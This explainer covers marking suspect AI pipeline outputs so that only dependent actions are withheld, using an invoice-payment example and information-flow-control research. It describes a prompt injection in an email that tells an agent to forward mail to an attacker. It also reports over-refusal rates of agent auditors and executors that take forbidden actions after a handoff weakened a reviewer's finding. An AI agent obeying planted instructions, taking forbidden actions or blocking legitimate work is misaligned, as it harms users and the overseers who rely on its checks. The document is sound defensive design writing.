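# Marking suspect outputs in AI pipelines so that only dependent actions are withheld

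## What it means to mark a suspect output and keep running

An AI pipeline is a program that splits a job into steps and passes the output of one step to the next. A step may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool such as a database, or ordinary code. Many pipelines also contain checks, such as a rule that tests whether figures add up or a second model that reviews the first one's answer. When a check rejects an output in the middle of a run, the pipeline can halt, or it can continue and pass the output along unmarked. A third option is to attach a marker to the output, copy the marker onto whatever later steps build from it, and withhold only the actions that carry a marker. Versions of this third design have existed for years in processors, operating systems and data warehouses, and researchers are now adapting it to AI. Other names for the marker are taint, poison and label.

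### An invoice pipeline with one wrong figure

Companies already process invoices with pipelines of this kind. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes one with five components, which sort, split and parse supplier documents, extract the fields with a language model and validate the result. The validator checks, among other things, whether subtotal plus tax equals the total and whether the invoice date comes before the due date. A document that fails, or whose confidence score falls below a threshold (typically 80 to 90%), goes to a human reviewer, who spends about 45 seconds on it. Setting a document aside is easy here because each one passes through mostly on its own, but it gets harder once later steps combine several outputs.

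Suppose a pipeline also pays the invoices. It extracts the amounts from three supplier invoices (E1, E2 and E3) and reads a register of the suppliers' bank details (R). It issues three payments (P1, P2 and P3), each based on the matching invoice and R, and writes a monthly report (M) from all three invoices. A check against the purchase orders flags E2 because the extracted amount is 8,400 euros and the order is for 840.

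E2 is now a suspect output. It is also the marker's origin, the output where the marker starts. A dependent is any step, stored item or action that used a marked output, directly or through other steps. P2 and M are dependents of E2 because they both read it. A budget forecast built from M would also be a dependent, even though the forecasting step did not read the invoice. To find dependents, the pipeline needs a record of which outputs each step read. The provenance graph is this record drawn with arrows from inputs to outputs. Here it has nine arrows, two into each payment and three into the report.

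Making the payments and sending the report to its readers are external actions, meaning they have effects outside the pipeline. Each action passes through a gate, a point outside the model where code reads the action's markers and releases or holds it. When E2 is marked, the gate holds P2 and M and releases P1 and P3. If the check flags R instead, the report's outcome is reversed.

| Action | Built from | Check flags E2 | Check flags R |
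|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | E1, R | goes out | held |
| P2 | E2, R | held | held |
| P3 | E3, R | goes out | held |
| M | E1, E2, E3 | held | goes out |

The gate uses the graph to determine which actions wait, regardless of how serious the error is. Any proof that P1 is free of E2 therefore depends on the record being complete. Holding an action doesn't cancel the work behind it. The pipeline can keep drafting M with the marker attached, and if a reviewer finds that the buyer had raised the order to 8,400 euros after all, the finished draft can go out unchanged.

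### What each response costs

dbt, a widely used tool that builds the tables of a data warehouse in order of dependency and tests them along the way, offers all three responses as settings. According to dbt Labs' *About dbt build command*, a failed test on one table makes dbt skip the tables built from it. If the user lowers the test's severity to "warn", dbt builds them anyway. With the fail-fast flag, dbt exits at the first failure and cuts off any builds still in progress, according to dbt Labs' *Failing fast*. dbt has the full list of dependencies before the run starts, but AI pipelines often don't. An agent, a model that chooses its own next steps, decides what to read as it goes, so the pipeline has to record the dependencies during the run.

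Halting is the simplest response to build. In OpenAI's kit for programming agents, a failed check can trigger a tripwire that throws an error and halts execution (*Guardrails*). In the invoice pipeline, halting would leave two suppliers unpaid because of a misread figure on a third supplier's invoice. Halting might be tolerable if checks rarely flagged good work, but some flag it often. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), an automatic auditor of agents' tool calls flagged 40.8% of harmless tasks and blocked 32.9%. Even after refinements, it flagged 27.6% and blocked 19.7%.

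Stopping too much loses legitimate work even when something really is wrong. Dai and Wang (2026), in *AgentGuard*, gave a coding agent multi-step tasks in which one step was a trap, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, and the rest was legitimate. Rules learned from past failures cut the share of runs with abnormal behaviour from 69.0% to 26.7%. Successful completions rose much less, from 21.7% to 35.0%, and Dai and Wang name over-refusal as the main limitation of their rules. These rules are instructions to the agent that no gate enforces, but they present the same difficulty of dealing with the bad step without abandoning the good ones.

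Continuing after a flag does no immediate harm, but the error may be harder to detect later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases where one agent accepts another's wrong output as valid input, starting a chain of errors. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, measured such a chain by planting 346 wrong figures in a pipeline of four agents that writes financial analyses. The first agent extracts figures from company filings, the second computes changes and ratios, the third turns these into prose and the fourth reviews the text. A model acting as auditor, without access to the true figures, caught 72.0% of the planted errors in the first agent's output but only 50.9% in the final text. By then, a wrong cost figure has become a percentage rise and then a fluent sentence about "significant cost headwinds".

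Singh and Pawar also varied where the pipeline checks its figures. When it checked only at the end, 58.4% of the planted errors survived. When it ran the same kind of check at every handoff and passed corrections along, 16.2% survived. The checks compared the text with reference figures, which many pipelines lack, but both arrangements had them, so the difference comes from acting early. A pipeline that flags E2 at extraction and then ignores the flag misses its best chance to catch the error.

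The most direct comparison of the responses is in *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that records what each agent reads and traces forward from a flagged output. In one test, agents run a smart home. A planner issues a device schedule with a corrupted entry. An assistant reads the schedule and switches a desk lamp at users' request, while a separate automation agent runs two other devices without ever reading it. The alert comes 15 seconds after the assistant starts work. With no response, 13 wrong lamp commands per run still go through after the alert. Blocking the planner's output at that point still lets all 13 through, because the assistant has already read the schedule. Blocking every device command stops the wrong lamp commands but also stops all 10 of the automation agent's good commands. Withholding only the commands that trace back to the flagged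 output stops all 13 wrong commands and lets all 10 good ones through.

In a house this small, shutting down the planner's whole team worked equally well for the devices. On larger workflows, it prevented every later faulty action in only 15 of 54 runs, because the bad data had crossed into other teams. Zhan and colleagues also compared their system with the built-in controls of A2A, Google's framework for connecting agents. Cancelling the faulty agent's tasks prevented all leaks in 12 of 42 runs. Cancelling everything prevented all leaks in all 42, but kept work (the share of unaffected work that still completes after a flag without being redone) was zero. Tracing dependents also prevented all leaks in all 42 runs, with median kept work of 83% in its plain version and 100% in a version that computes the least disruptive set of actions to block.

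Those figures come from comparisons in which the experimenters supplied the alert themselves and pointed it at the true origin, so they measure containment and provide little evidence about the quality of checks. Marking also does not repair anything. In the smart home, the lamp was safe after the late alert, but the assistant gave no correct answers because the bad schedule was already in its memory.

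Keeping the record also adds overhead. Each handoff took 165 to 836 milliseconds with the provenance layer and 146 to 582 without it. Over whole workflows, this difference was mostly small compared with the time the agents spent working, and total running time stayed within 8.5% of A2A's in either direction. The delay hardly matters for a pipeline that pays invoices. The larger burden is probably organisational, because every read has to go through a component that records it, and someone has to review what the gate holds.

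### The NaT bit

The simplest working example of the design is a single bit in Intel's Itanium processor. Reading from memory is slow, so a compiler may move a read ahead of the test that determines whether the program needs the value. Microsoft's *The Itanium processor, part 7* (2015) gives the example of a function that returns an element of an array if some condition holds, and a default value otherwise. Fetching the element early saves time when the condition is usually true. But when the condition is false, the caller may pass a null pointer in place of the array. The early read then fails and crashes the program, even though the program would not have used the value.

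Itanium avoids this by letting the compiler tag a read as speculative. If a tagged read fails, the processor sets a 65th bit attached to the 64-bit register, called the NaT bit (for "Not a Thing"), and continues to the next instruction instead of raising a fault. Arithmetic on a NaT value yields another NaT value, so the bit carries through the calculation automatically. If the condition turns out false, the program discards the result and the failure has no effect. If it turns out true, an instruction named chk.s checks the bit and jumps to recovery code if it is set. That code repeats the reads normally, so any real fault occurs where the program can handle it. One check on the final result is enough, because the bit would have reached it from any earlier step. If a program omits the check and tries to write a NaT value to memory with an ordinary store, the processor raises a fault.

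The parts correspond closely to those of the invoice pipeline. The failed read is the origin, the bit is the marker, the sums computed from the register are the dependents, and chk.s acts as the gate. Calculations that don't use the register continue normally, like P1 and P3.

Marking suspect results is easier on Itanium, though. An addition has only two inputs, and the processor has access to both, whereas a model call may take in fifty pages and rely on one line of them. The bit is also always correct, because the processor sets it only when a read has failed, and does so before any other instruction can use the result. A check on an AI output can be wrong, and it may finish after another step has already used the output.

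### Markers set by source and markers set by verdict

Much of the work on markers for AI agents comes from security, and it marks data on arrival according to its source. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains a prompt injection, which is text planted in what the agent reads to steer its behaviour. It tells the agent to forward the top message in the mailbox to an attacker. The paper's system labels the email as untrusted because of its origin, so nobody has to recognise the attack. Once the agent has such an email in its context, the system refuses consequential actions such as sending mail to an outside address.

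Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes the same scheme as three steps: labelling data, passing the labels on to anything derived from it, and checking them before each tool call. A policy engine does the checking without relying on the model's judgement. GitHub's command-line coding assistant and Microsoft's framework for building agents both have experimental versions.

Unlike a source label, the marker on E2 records that this particular output failed a check. A source label would mark the invoice as trusted, because it came from a known supplier through the usual channel. The mistake arose inside the pipeline, when the extraction step misread a figure. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that language models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted. Treating every supplier invoice as untrusted would not help, because the gate would then hold all three payments every month.

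Linux offers a precedent in how it handles corrupt memory. When hardware reports that a page of memory is corrupt, Linux can declare the page "poisoned", kill the processes associated with it and avoid the page from then on (Kleen, 2009, *hwpoison*). The rest of the machine keeps running. If an administrator turns recovery off, every memory failure brings the whole system down.

Source markers and verdict markers can share nearly all their machinery (the rules for passing a marker on, the provenance graph and the gate), but verdict markers are less reliable. A marker recording that an email came from outside is correct whether or not the email is malicious, whereas a check can wrongly flag E2 or wrongly pass it. In an analysis of 575 errors made by a model that screens agents' actions, *StepGuard* (2026) counts 307 false alarms and 268 misses. Of the false alarms, 43.6% concerned harmless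 uses of sensitive tools. In the invoice pipeline, a false alarm delays one payment and a report, while a miss results in a supplier being paid ten times what the order allows. A scheme built on verdicts therefore needs a way to withdraw a marker, and it offers no guarantee against errors that no check flags.

A verdict also differs from a source marker in timing, because the marker is in place before anything reads the data, while the verdict has to wait for the check. By default, the input checks in OpenAI's kit run alongside the agent to save time, so the agent may already have used tools when the tripwire fires. A setting makes the agent wait for the check. Other faults stay hidden until something downstream goes visibly wrong. Across 95 failed runs, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found a median of five recorded hops between the point where an error entered and its first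 symptom. A pipeline can treat every output as suspect until its check finishes, which prevents actions from running before the verdict, but then every action has to wait, and faults that the check misses still get through. If the flag on E2 arrives after P2 has gone out, marking E2 can't recover the money, but it can still keep the wrong figure out of the report.

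## Choosing what to mark and what the marker records

A check on an AI output can pass it, reject it, return an uncertain result or time out. It may also not have run yet when another step needs the output. Only a pass should leave the output unmarked. In every other case the output may be wrong, but each case takes different work to find out, so the marker has to record which one applies.

| Verdict on E2 | Marker? | What normally settles it |
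|---|---|---|
| Pass | no | nothing further |
| Reject | yes | a reviewer, or a new extraction that passes |
| Uncertain | yes | more evidence, or a person's judgement |
| Check timed out | yes | running the check again |
| Not yet checked | yes, provisionally | the check finishing with a pass |

Treating a timeout as a pass would let outputs through unchecked whenever the system is busy, while treating it as a rejection would send reviewers outputs that nobody has found fault with. A provisional marker causes little delay if the check is quick, because a pass removes it automatically. Some pipelines might let harmless actions, such as saving a draft, go ahead on unchecked outputs, but a payment should wait until the output passes.

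Designers are most tempted to treat "uncertain" as a pass. Tan (2026) gives an example in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* from the analysis of an aircraft wing spar. Engineers compute stress on a mesh of small elements and refine the mesh until the result settles. Between the medium and fine meshes, the stress in one part rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9% when the rules allowed only 5%. The higher figure was still only about half the material's limit of 469 megapascals, but the evaluation program returned "not converged" and referred the question to an engineer because the rules required the stress to have settled as well as to be low.

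Tan notes that if the checking program is sound, a pass guarantees only that the output meets the rule as written, which may not cover everything the organisation wanted. For example, a pass from the purchase-order check means that the amount matches the order, even if the goods never arrived.

### Contract checks between agents

The purchase-order check compares an output with something the company has already agreed. *Maat* (Elina, 2026) describes a layer of code that makes such comparisons at the handoffs between agents. Before the next agent reads a handoff, the layer tests it against a versioned contract containing facts such as price limits, approved parties and required fields. The layer uses no language model, so the same handoff and configuration always produce the same verdict. In one demonstration, a pricing agent applies a 40% discount where the contract allows 10%. The data is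 well formed and the arithmetic is right, but Maat rejects the handoff before the invoicing agent can use it.

Maat has three modes. "Off" runs no checks, "warn" logs findings and lets the workflow continue, and "intervene" stops the chain or sends it to a recovery path. Elina recommends starting a new contract in warn mode to see what the contract would have blocked. None of the modes marks dependents, but a finding identifies the rule, the handoff and the agent that produced the output, which is most of the information needed to start marking.

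The benchmark covers 522 trials of six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents, all running Claude Haiku 4.5, with errors planted in their data. The first version of the paper reported that intervening improved correctness in all six workflows. Elina withdrew that claim after finding that the scoring programs for three of them counted any early halt as a prevented error. In a manual review of all 94 halts, 45 had stopped a planted error, 13 had stopped some other real error, one was a justified escalation and 35 were false alarms.

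| Workflow | Halts | False alarms | Change in score, creditable runs only | Change in score, other halts counted as failed work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| E-commerce | 18 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

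The fourth column keeps only the runs that finished or that halted on a verified error, so it measures how well Maat works when it is right. For hospital triage, that leaves 9 of 25 pairs of runs. The last column is closer to what a user of this version would have experienced, and in four workflows the user would have done better without Maat.

None of the false alarms came from the agents. In 22 cases, state left over from earlier trials had switched the validator to its strictest setting, which required a record of where each value came from but checked only one place for it. In eight cases, the validator treated a legitimately empty answer, such as a patient having no allergies, as missing data. Faults like these produce false markers in batches. If each marker records the rule that set it and the rule's version, engineers who fix the rule can find and reconsider the whole batch.

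A check that raises no finding may not have passed anything. Elina lists several other explanations: the defect never arose, an earlier finding stopped the run first, the agent corrected the fault itself, or the rule was reading the wrong field. A pipeline should therefore record each pass explicitly against a particular output and treat a missing record as "not yet checked".

### "No value" or a marked value

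Once a check has rejected E2, the pipeline can replace the figure with an explicit "no value" or keep the 8,400 with a marker attached. Itanium had no such choice because a failed read, unlike a misread invoice, leaves nothing worth keeping.

Tan gives a formal account of the first option. A gate, in Tan's sense, is a rule that decides for an input *i* and an AI output *o* whether the workflow may admit *o* as the result of that unit of work. (This gate judges outputs, as the purchase-order check does. The gate in the invoice pipeline reads markers and holds actions.) Each unit also has a declared fallback *F*, such as generating the output again, doing the work by hand or passing the case to a person. The released output is then:

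- *o*, if the gate admits it
- *F(i)*, if the gate refuses it

*F(i)* is empty, written ⊥, when the fallback produces nothing. Rejecting a bad output therefore prevents its release but doesn't guarantee a usable replacement, and anything the fallback does produce may also be wrong. Tan treats the fallback's availability and quality as needing separate evidence. In the wing-spar workflow, the AI had up to three attempts to write a program for drawing the part that would pass the gate. If they all failed, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same gate, or the work would have stopped. The AI's first program passed all 23 checks, so the study provides no evidence about how well the fallback works.

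For E2, the fallback might be a second extraction, then referral to a clerk. If the clerk is away until next month, the supplier goes unpaid even if the check was good.

Suppose E1 is for 1,200 euros and E3 for 2,000. The two representations then lead to different results.

| Later task | E2 replaced by "no value" | E2 kept as 8,400 with a marker |
|---|---|---|
| Review | the reviewer reopens the invoice | the reviewer sees 8,400 next to the ordered 840 |
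| Repair | someone extracts the amount again | the tenfold difference suggests a misplaced decimal point |
| Full report | the pipeline can't compute a total | a draft with a total of 11,600 waits at the gate |
| Report without E2 | total of 3,200 for two invoices | the same, if the reporting step leaves the marked figure out |
| A step ignores the marker | the wrong figure can't get through | the wrong figure can get through |

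The report that omits one invoice is often the most useful thing to send while E2 is under review. It doesn't use the 8,400, so the gate can release it, but it has to state the omission. Many database and spreadsheet functions skip blanks when summing a column, so they would return 3,200 without warning that an invoice is missing. The pipeline also has to distinguish "no value" from zero and from a legitimately empty field, or it will repeat Maat's mistake with the allergies.

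A pipeline can use both representations, storing the marked figure for the reviewer and for steps that carry markers properly, and giving "no value" to older code that would drop the marker. The payment step probably belongs with the code that gets "no value", since a held payment of 8,400 is useful only if the figure turns out to be right.

### How doubt disappears at a handoff

It is not enough for the extraction agent to note in its answer that the amount looks odd, because most steps pass on a conclusion without the level of confidence behind it. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent choosing between three search queries. In one case it gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02, and in another 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. Both times it sends the top query, and the search tool receives the same text. The agent's uncertainty, measured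 as entropy, is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 in the second, almost the maximum for three options. After the handoff it is zero in both. The paper uses "confidence laundering" to mean that the next component treats an uncertain decision as reliable because it arrives complete and well formed.

The argument is logically convincing, but the experiments behind it are small. Shi and colleagues had Qwen-1.5B, a small language model, answer each question 20 times with the help of web search, and counted it as uncertain when the answers differed in meaning. They then tried to predict that uncertainty from what a handoff might contain. The model's internal states predicted it better than the answer did, whether the answer came alone, with a score or with a written description of the doubt. Because this measures how consistent the model's answers are, it would miss an error that the model repeats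 all 20 times, such as misreading an invoice in the same way.

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that flags lose force. In its tests, a reviewing model finds a reason to stop, such as a missing approval. A second model call writes a handoff, and an executor that sees the handoff but not the underlying policy chooses an action. The reviewer found the problem in all 1,296 episodes. When the handoff carried the finding in its original form, no executor took a forbidden action. When the handoff left the unresolved approval to the next agent, the finding lost its force in 76.7% of cases and the executor took a forbidden action in 60.8%. Compression over several simulated handoffs weakened the finding in 97.2% of cases, and the executor took a forbidden action in 31.9%. The text often still mentioned the missing approval but described it as a formality.

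Sun and colleagues also tried two remedies on the same set of damaged handoffs. Restoring the full finding cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation cut them to 1.6%, but left the handoff just as misleading for any later agent that reads it. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers designed the handoffs to make the finding hard to preserve, so the rates don't indicate how often this happens in practice. The results are still a good reason to store the marker as data beside the text, where ordinary code can copy it without a model rephrasing it.

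However, later agents don't accept everything they receive. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) examined 576 handoffs in which agents passed on a stance. In 366 of them, the stance differed from what the receiving agent would have concluded from the evidence alone, and in 42% of those the receiver changed it. On average, it moved 24% of the way back to its own view. Agents copied the stance in 76% of handoffs from the same model and 53% from a different one. Using different models at successive steps may therefore catch some errors, but this partial correction doesn't replace a marker.

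### The fields of a marker

Each finding that Sun and colleagues passed along had four parts: an instruction to stop, the condition still to be met, who can resolve it, and what to do in the meantime. When they restored all but one part to the damaged handoffs, leaving out the stop instruction did the most harm. Only 40.6% of executors then recognised the finding as binding, and 7.0% took a forbidden action. When they left out any other part, recognition stayed above 90% and no executor took a forbidden action.

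In the invoice pipeline, code at the gate stops the action if a marker is present. The marker's remaining fields matter later, when someone has to resolve the problem.

| Field | Example for E2 | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | the extraction of invoice 2 | If E2 and E3 are both suspect and a reviewer clears E2, the pipeline can't tell that the report must still wait for E3. |
| Output version | first extraction | A second extraction reads 840. Approval of the new figure could release the old payment of 8,400. |
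| Reason | purchase-order check, version 3: found 8,400, expected 840 | The reviewer has to repeat the investigation, and nobody can trace the markers set by a faulty rule. |
| Time | 10:42 on 3 March | The pipeline can't tell which steps read E2 before the flag and may already have acted. |
| Who may clear it | the accounts payable manager | Any later agent may decide that the matter is settled, or everyone may leave it to someone else. |

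Versions need care because repairs create new ones. In Tan's workflow, before the program that builds the mesh uses a geometry, it checks that the gate admitted that geometry and that the admitted program produced it. A file name wouldn't be enough for these checks. The rules also have versions, and changing a rule means re-evaluating every gate that relies on it.

The reason should state what the doubt is about. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that proposes a vocabulary for such records, uses the term "object drift" for doubt about one thing that a later step reads as doubt about another. For example, a later step could read a flag on the amount of E2 as a warning about the supplier and hold up the supplier's other invoices. The survey also describes "role mismatch", where a signal meant for diagnosis controls an action. A score designed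 for sorting a review queue may be a poor basis for blocking payments.

### Yes or no, levels, or a number

A yes/no marker is the easiest to enforce, but it gives a payment and an internal draft the same treatment.

Ordered levels, such as "unchecked", "uncertain" and "rejected", let the gate apply different limits to different actions, and a step that reads several inputs can take the worst level among them. The levels must all measure the same thing, though. A scale that put "approved by a person" above "passed the arithmetic check" would have no clear meaning. Tan declines to rank ways of accepting an AI output on a single scale because they guarantee different things. A sound deterministic check establishes something about the particular output, a statistical check describes a population of outputs, and a person's approval establishes only that someone with authority released the output.

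A reviewer needs to know whether the alternative reading of E2 was 840 or 8,490, and a score of 0.55 wouldn't show that. Single scores do pass easily between components, as Xia and colleagues observe, and they look more informative than levels. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead passes on a list of candidate answers, each with a weight and some of the model's internal state, and revises the weights as evidence arrives. In tests with two models on four sets of questions, it was more accurate than four other methods in all eight combinations. On yes/no questions with Qwen3-8B, it scored 0.831, against 0.787 for the best alternative. The full method needs access to the model's internals, which many pipelines don't have, but any pipeline could adopt a cruder version by listing the rival readings in the marker's reason field.

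Numbers may also have little effect on the agents that read them. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, the drift in stance along a chain was 0.097 when agents passed on the full message, 0.067 when they passed on the written reason without the numbers, and 0.021 when they passed on the numbers without the reason.

A gate in code can reliably apply a numeric threshold, but the threshold has to correspond to a known error rate. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that no more than 1% of the amounts it accepts are wrong. If the threshold is fixed in advance and the cases are independent, Tan calculates that the company would need 299 accepted amounts, all verified as correct, because 0.99^299 is just below 0.05. For an error rate of 0.1%, it would need 2,995. At three invoices a month, collecting even 299 would take more than eight years, and the count would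 restart after any material change to the extraction model.

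## Carrying the marker through model calls

The marker on E2 stops P2 only if the payment step passes it on. As a basic rule, a step's output carries the union of the markers on everything the step read. If a pipeline uses levels instead of lists of origins, the output takes the most restrictive level among the step's inputs.

### Denning's lattice

The rule comes from work on keeping secrets in shared computers. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, gives every file and variable a security class and defines an operator, ⊕, that combines classes. If a program computes a value from *n* objects with classes A₁ to Aₙ, the value belongs to the class

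A₁ ⊕ A₂ ⊕ … ⊕ Aₙ

The program may write the value to another object only if information may flow from this combined class to that object's class. Denning shows that, under mild assumptions, the classes form a lattice, so any two classes have a least upper bound. The ⊕ operator returns this bound, which is the least restrictive class that is at least as restrictive as both.

Denning's examples include markers written as sets of categories, such as medical, financial and criminal records, and markers written as ranked levels, from unclassified to top secret. The operator ⊕ takes the union of two sets or the higher of two levels.

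The operator doesn't depend on how the program combines the values, so a rule from 1976 still works for a language model. Nobody can tell by inspection what the model does with its inputs, but applying the rule only requires knowing what they were. The order of combination doesn't matter either, so a report that merges E1 and E2 before adding E3 gets the same marker as one that starts with E3.

Suppose the purchase-order check rejects E2 and returns "uncertain" for E3. Applying the rule step by step gives:

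| Output | Reads | Origins (union) | Level (most restrictive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | E1, R | none | clear |
| P2 | E2, R | E2 | rejected |
| P3 | E3, R | E3 | uncertain |
| M | E1, E2, E3 | E2, E3 | rejected |
| Budget forecast | M | E2, E3 | rejected |

A pipeline that uses levels should store a separate level for each origin. If M is marked only "rejected", then once a reviewer clears E2, no one can tell from the marker that only E3 is still in doubt. Denning describes a similar combination of levels and categories in ADEPT, an early time-sharing system.

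### Decisions that a value steers

Copying markers along with data misses cases where a value affects an action without appearing in it. Suppose the pipeline postpones P3 to next month whenever the three invoices total more than 10,000 euros. With E2 at 8,400, the total is 11,600 and P3 is postponed. If E2 were 840, the amount ordered, the total would be 4,040 and supplier 3 would be paid on time. P3 takes its amount from E3 and its bank details from R, so it contains nothing from E2, but the wrong figure in E2 still delays it.

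Denning calls this an implicit flow, as opposed to the explicit flow of copying or computing. An implicit flow can occur even when the program does nothing. If the extraction step had instead turned a real 8,400 into 840, the total would have stayed under the limit and the pipeline would have paid supplier 3. No postponement step would have run, so nothing would have attached a marker to P3.

Denning gives a short program in which this gap lets a secret value reach an unclassified variable. The remedy is to have the compiler add the marker after the test, whether or not the conditional code ran. The invoice pipeline can do the same by treating the answer to "postpone?" as a separate output. That output depends on all three amounts and P3 reads it, so E2's marker reaches P3 whatever the answer is.

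*SPA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that keep data between queries, uses a version of this rule. Each step takes the labels of its inputs and of the conditions under which it runs, and the body of a loop takes the label of the list it runs through. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agent programs, finds that without such tracking the guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable. They are interchangeable in a prompt, because the model may treat any sentence in it as content or as an instruction.

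### The whole-context rule

An analyst can read ordinary code to see which test controls which action, but a language model makes comparable choices inside its weights, where there is no program text to read. The model produces each word of its answer using attention, which computes a weighted mix of information from the text so far. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that attention gives every input at least a little weight. Any text available to the model when it answers, called its context, may therefore influence any word of the answer.

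The safe rule is to mark everything the model produces after reading a marked item. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, concludes that developers can currently assume only that a model's output carries all the labels on its inputs. Costa and colleagues' system follows this rule by giving each response the labels of every message and tool description the model received. They call this sound but possibly too conservative.

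The idea is older than language models. Denning describes a processor, designed by Rotenberg, in which a process accumulates the security classes of every object it reads and passes them to whatever it writes next. A conversation with a model works the same way, since each answer becomes part of the context for the next.

How extraction is divided into calls therefore affects which outputs are marked. The invoice pipeline has so far used a separate call for each invoice. If one conversation extracts all three, the model has E2 in its context when it reads the third invoice. The rule then marks E3, and P3 inherits the marker.

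| How the pipeline extracts the amounts | Marked along with E2 | Actions that wait |
|---|---|---|
| A separate call for each invoice | nothing | P2, M |
| One conversation, in the order 1, 2, 3 | E3 | P2, P3, M |
| One conversation, invoice 2 first | E1, E3 | all four |
| One answer listing all three amounts, recorded as a single output | E1, E3 | all four |

With 100 invoices in one conversation and one rejected amount at a random position, the rule marks an average of 49.5 of the 99 good invoices.

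Many of these markers will be unnecessary, but some will be needed. If the model misread a decimal comma in invoice 2, that mistake is in its context when it reads invoice 3. It may misread the comma there the same way, including in fields that the purchase-order check doesn't cover.

The rule is less wasteful than it looks when applied to a whole answer. Xu, Li and colleagues studied model calls from 2,103 families of open-source projects and found that only 12 to 14% of the inputs did not reach the output. The rule is much less precise for parts of an answer. For example, invoice 1 certainly affects an answer that lists three amounts, but it may not affect the third amount.

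### Kinds of dependence

The marker should travel along every kind of dependence. The kind is still worth recording, because each leaves different traces and needs a different repair.

| Kind | Example | What reveals it later | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied content | P2 contains the figure 8,400 | matching text | replace the figure |
| Paraphrase or summary | M mentions "a sharp rise in spending" | comparing meanings | rewrite the passage |
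| Steered decision | the pipeline postpones P3 | a record of what the decision read, or a rerun without E2 | decide again |
| Shared conversation | the model extracts E3 with E2 in view | the conversation log | extract E3 in a clean context |
| Shared memory | next month's run recalls that supplier 2 "bills about 8,000" | an identifier stored with the note | correct the note and what used it |

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) offer a finer scale for how much of an input survives a model call in *Reachability Across the NL/PL Boundary*. At the top, the model copies a phrase word for word. Below that, it rewords the input, compresses it to a summary, or reduces it to a signal such as a score of 4 for a product review. At the bottom, the input leaves no trace. The full scheme, PRISM, has 25 labels, developed from 8,119 pairs of inputs and outputs from real programs. Agreement among three families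 of models assigning the labels was 0.77, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and 0.72 when human experts were included. So people and models can apply such categories fairly consistently, at least when they can see both the input and the output.

A steered decision may contain very little of its input. "Postpone", for example, doesn't include the 8,400 behind it. A pipeline that traced E2 only by searching later outputs for its content would miss that the decision depended on it.

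Citations don't solve this problem either. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes what influenced an outcome from what supports it. A false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. If M cites only E1 and E3 but the reporting model also read E2, the gate still needs the arrow from E2.

### Tags and central graphs

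A pipeline can attach the marker to the value as a tag, or record which values depend on which in a central provenance graph. Tags work well when all the code that handles a value supports them. In the system that *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes, a summary or paraphrase becomes a new record in memory and inherits the labels of all its source records.

A tag gets lost when a value passes through something that doesn't carry it, such as a spreadsheet export or an outside web service. According to *PACE* (2026), agents that use tools cross such boundaries routinely, which defeats schemes that need every transformation to carry a label. In PACE, the host program that runs the agent keeps a map of known values and their origins. Before a tool call goes out, the host freezes its arguments and compares each one with the map. Each argument keeps its own origins, so a payment's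 amount and account number can be traced to different sources. But if two invoices are both for 2,000 euros, matching by value alone can't identify which one the amount came from.

Verdicts are also easier to update in a central graph than in tags. Suppose E2 changes from "not yet checked" to "rejected". By then, a saved note, the forecast and M may all have copies of the old tag, and the pipeline would have to find and update each one. With a graph, the pipeline changes E2's status once, and the gate reads the new status when it looks up the ancestors of an arriving action. One sensible way to combine the two is to tag each value with a permanent identifier and keep the arrows and verdicts in the graph.

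The graph should be outside the model's control. *AGATE* (2026) describes an append-only execution graph that the system can rebuild by replaying the log. The rebuilt graph matched the live one in all 63 test scenarios on each of two platforms. Such protection seems uncommon, as Wang and colleagues found that the works they surveyed rarely reported tamper-evident records.

The time needed to keep the record depends on how much detail it contains. If the graph records only that each payment used the supplier register, a flag on one supplier's bank details holds all three payments. If it recorded individual rows, the flag would hold only the payment that used those details. But DAPLab, a database research group at Columbia University, reports that capturing provenance row by row can slow a query by a factor of 100 to more than 1,000. DAPLab's alternative rewrites each query so that the database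 enforces a rule about data flow while running the query. In one example, this raised the query time from 100 to 100.11 milliseconds. The method doesn't yet follow data from one tool call to the next, so it can't replace the pipeline's own graph.

### When the record misses a dependency

Under-marking starts when the graph is missing an arrow. If M reads E2 through a route that the graph doesn't record, the union rule doesn't include E2's marker, and M goes out unmarked.

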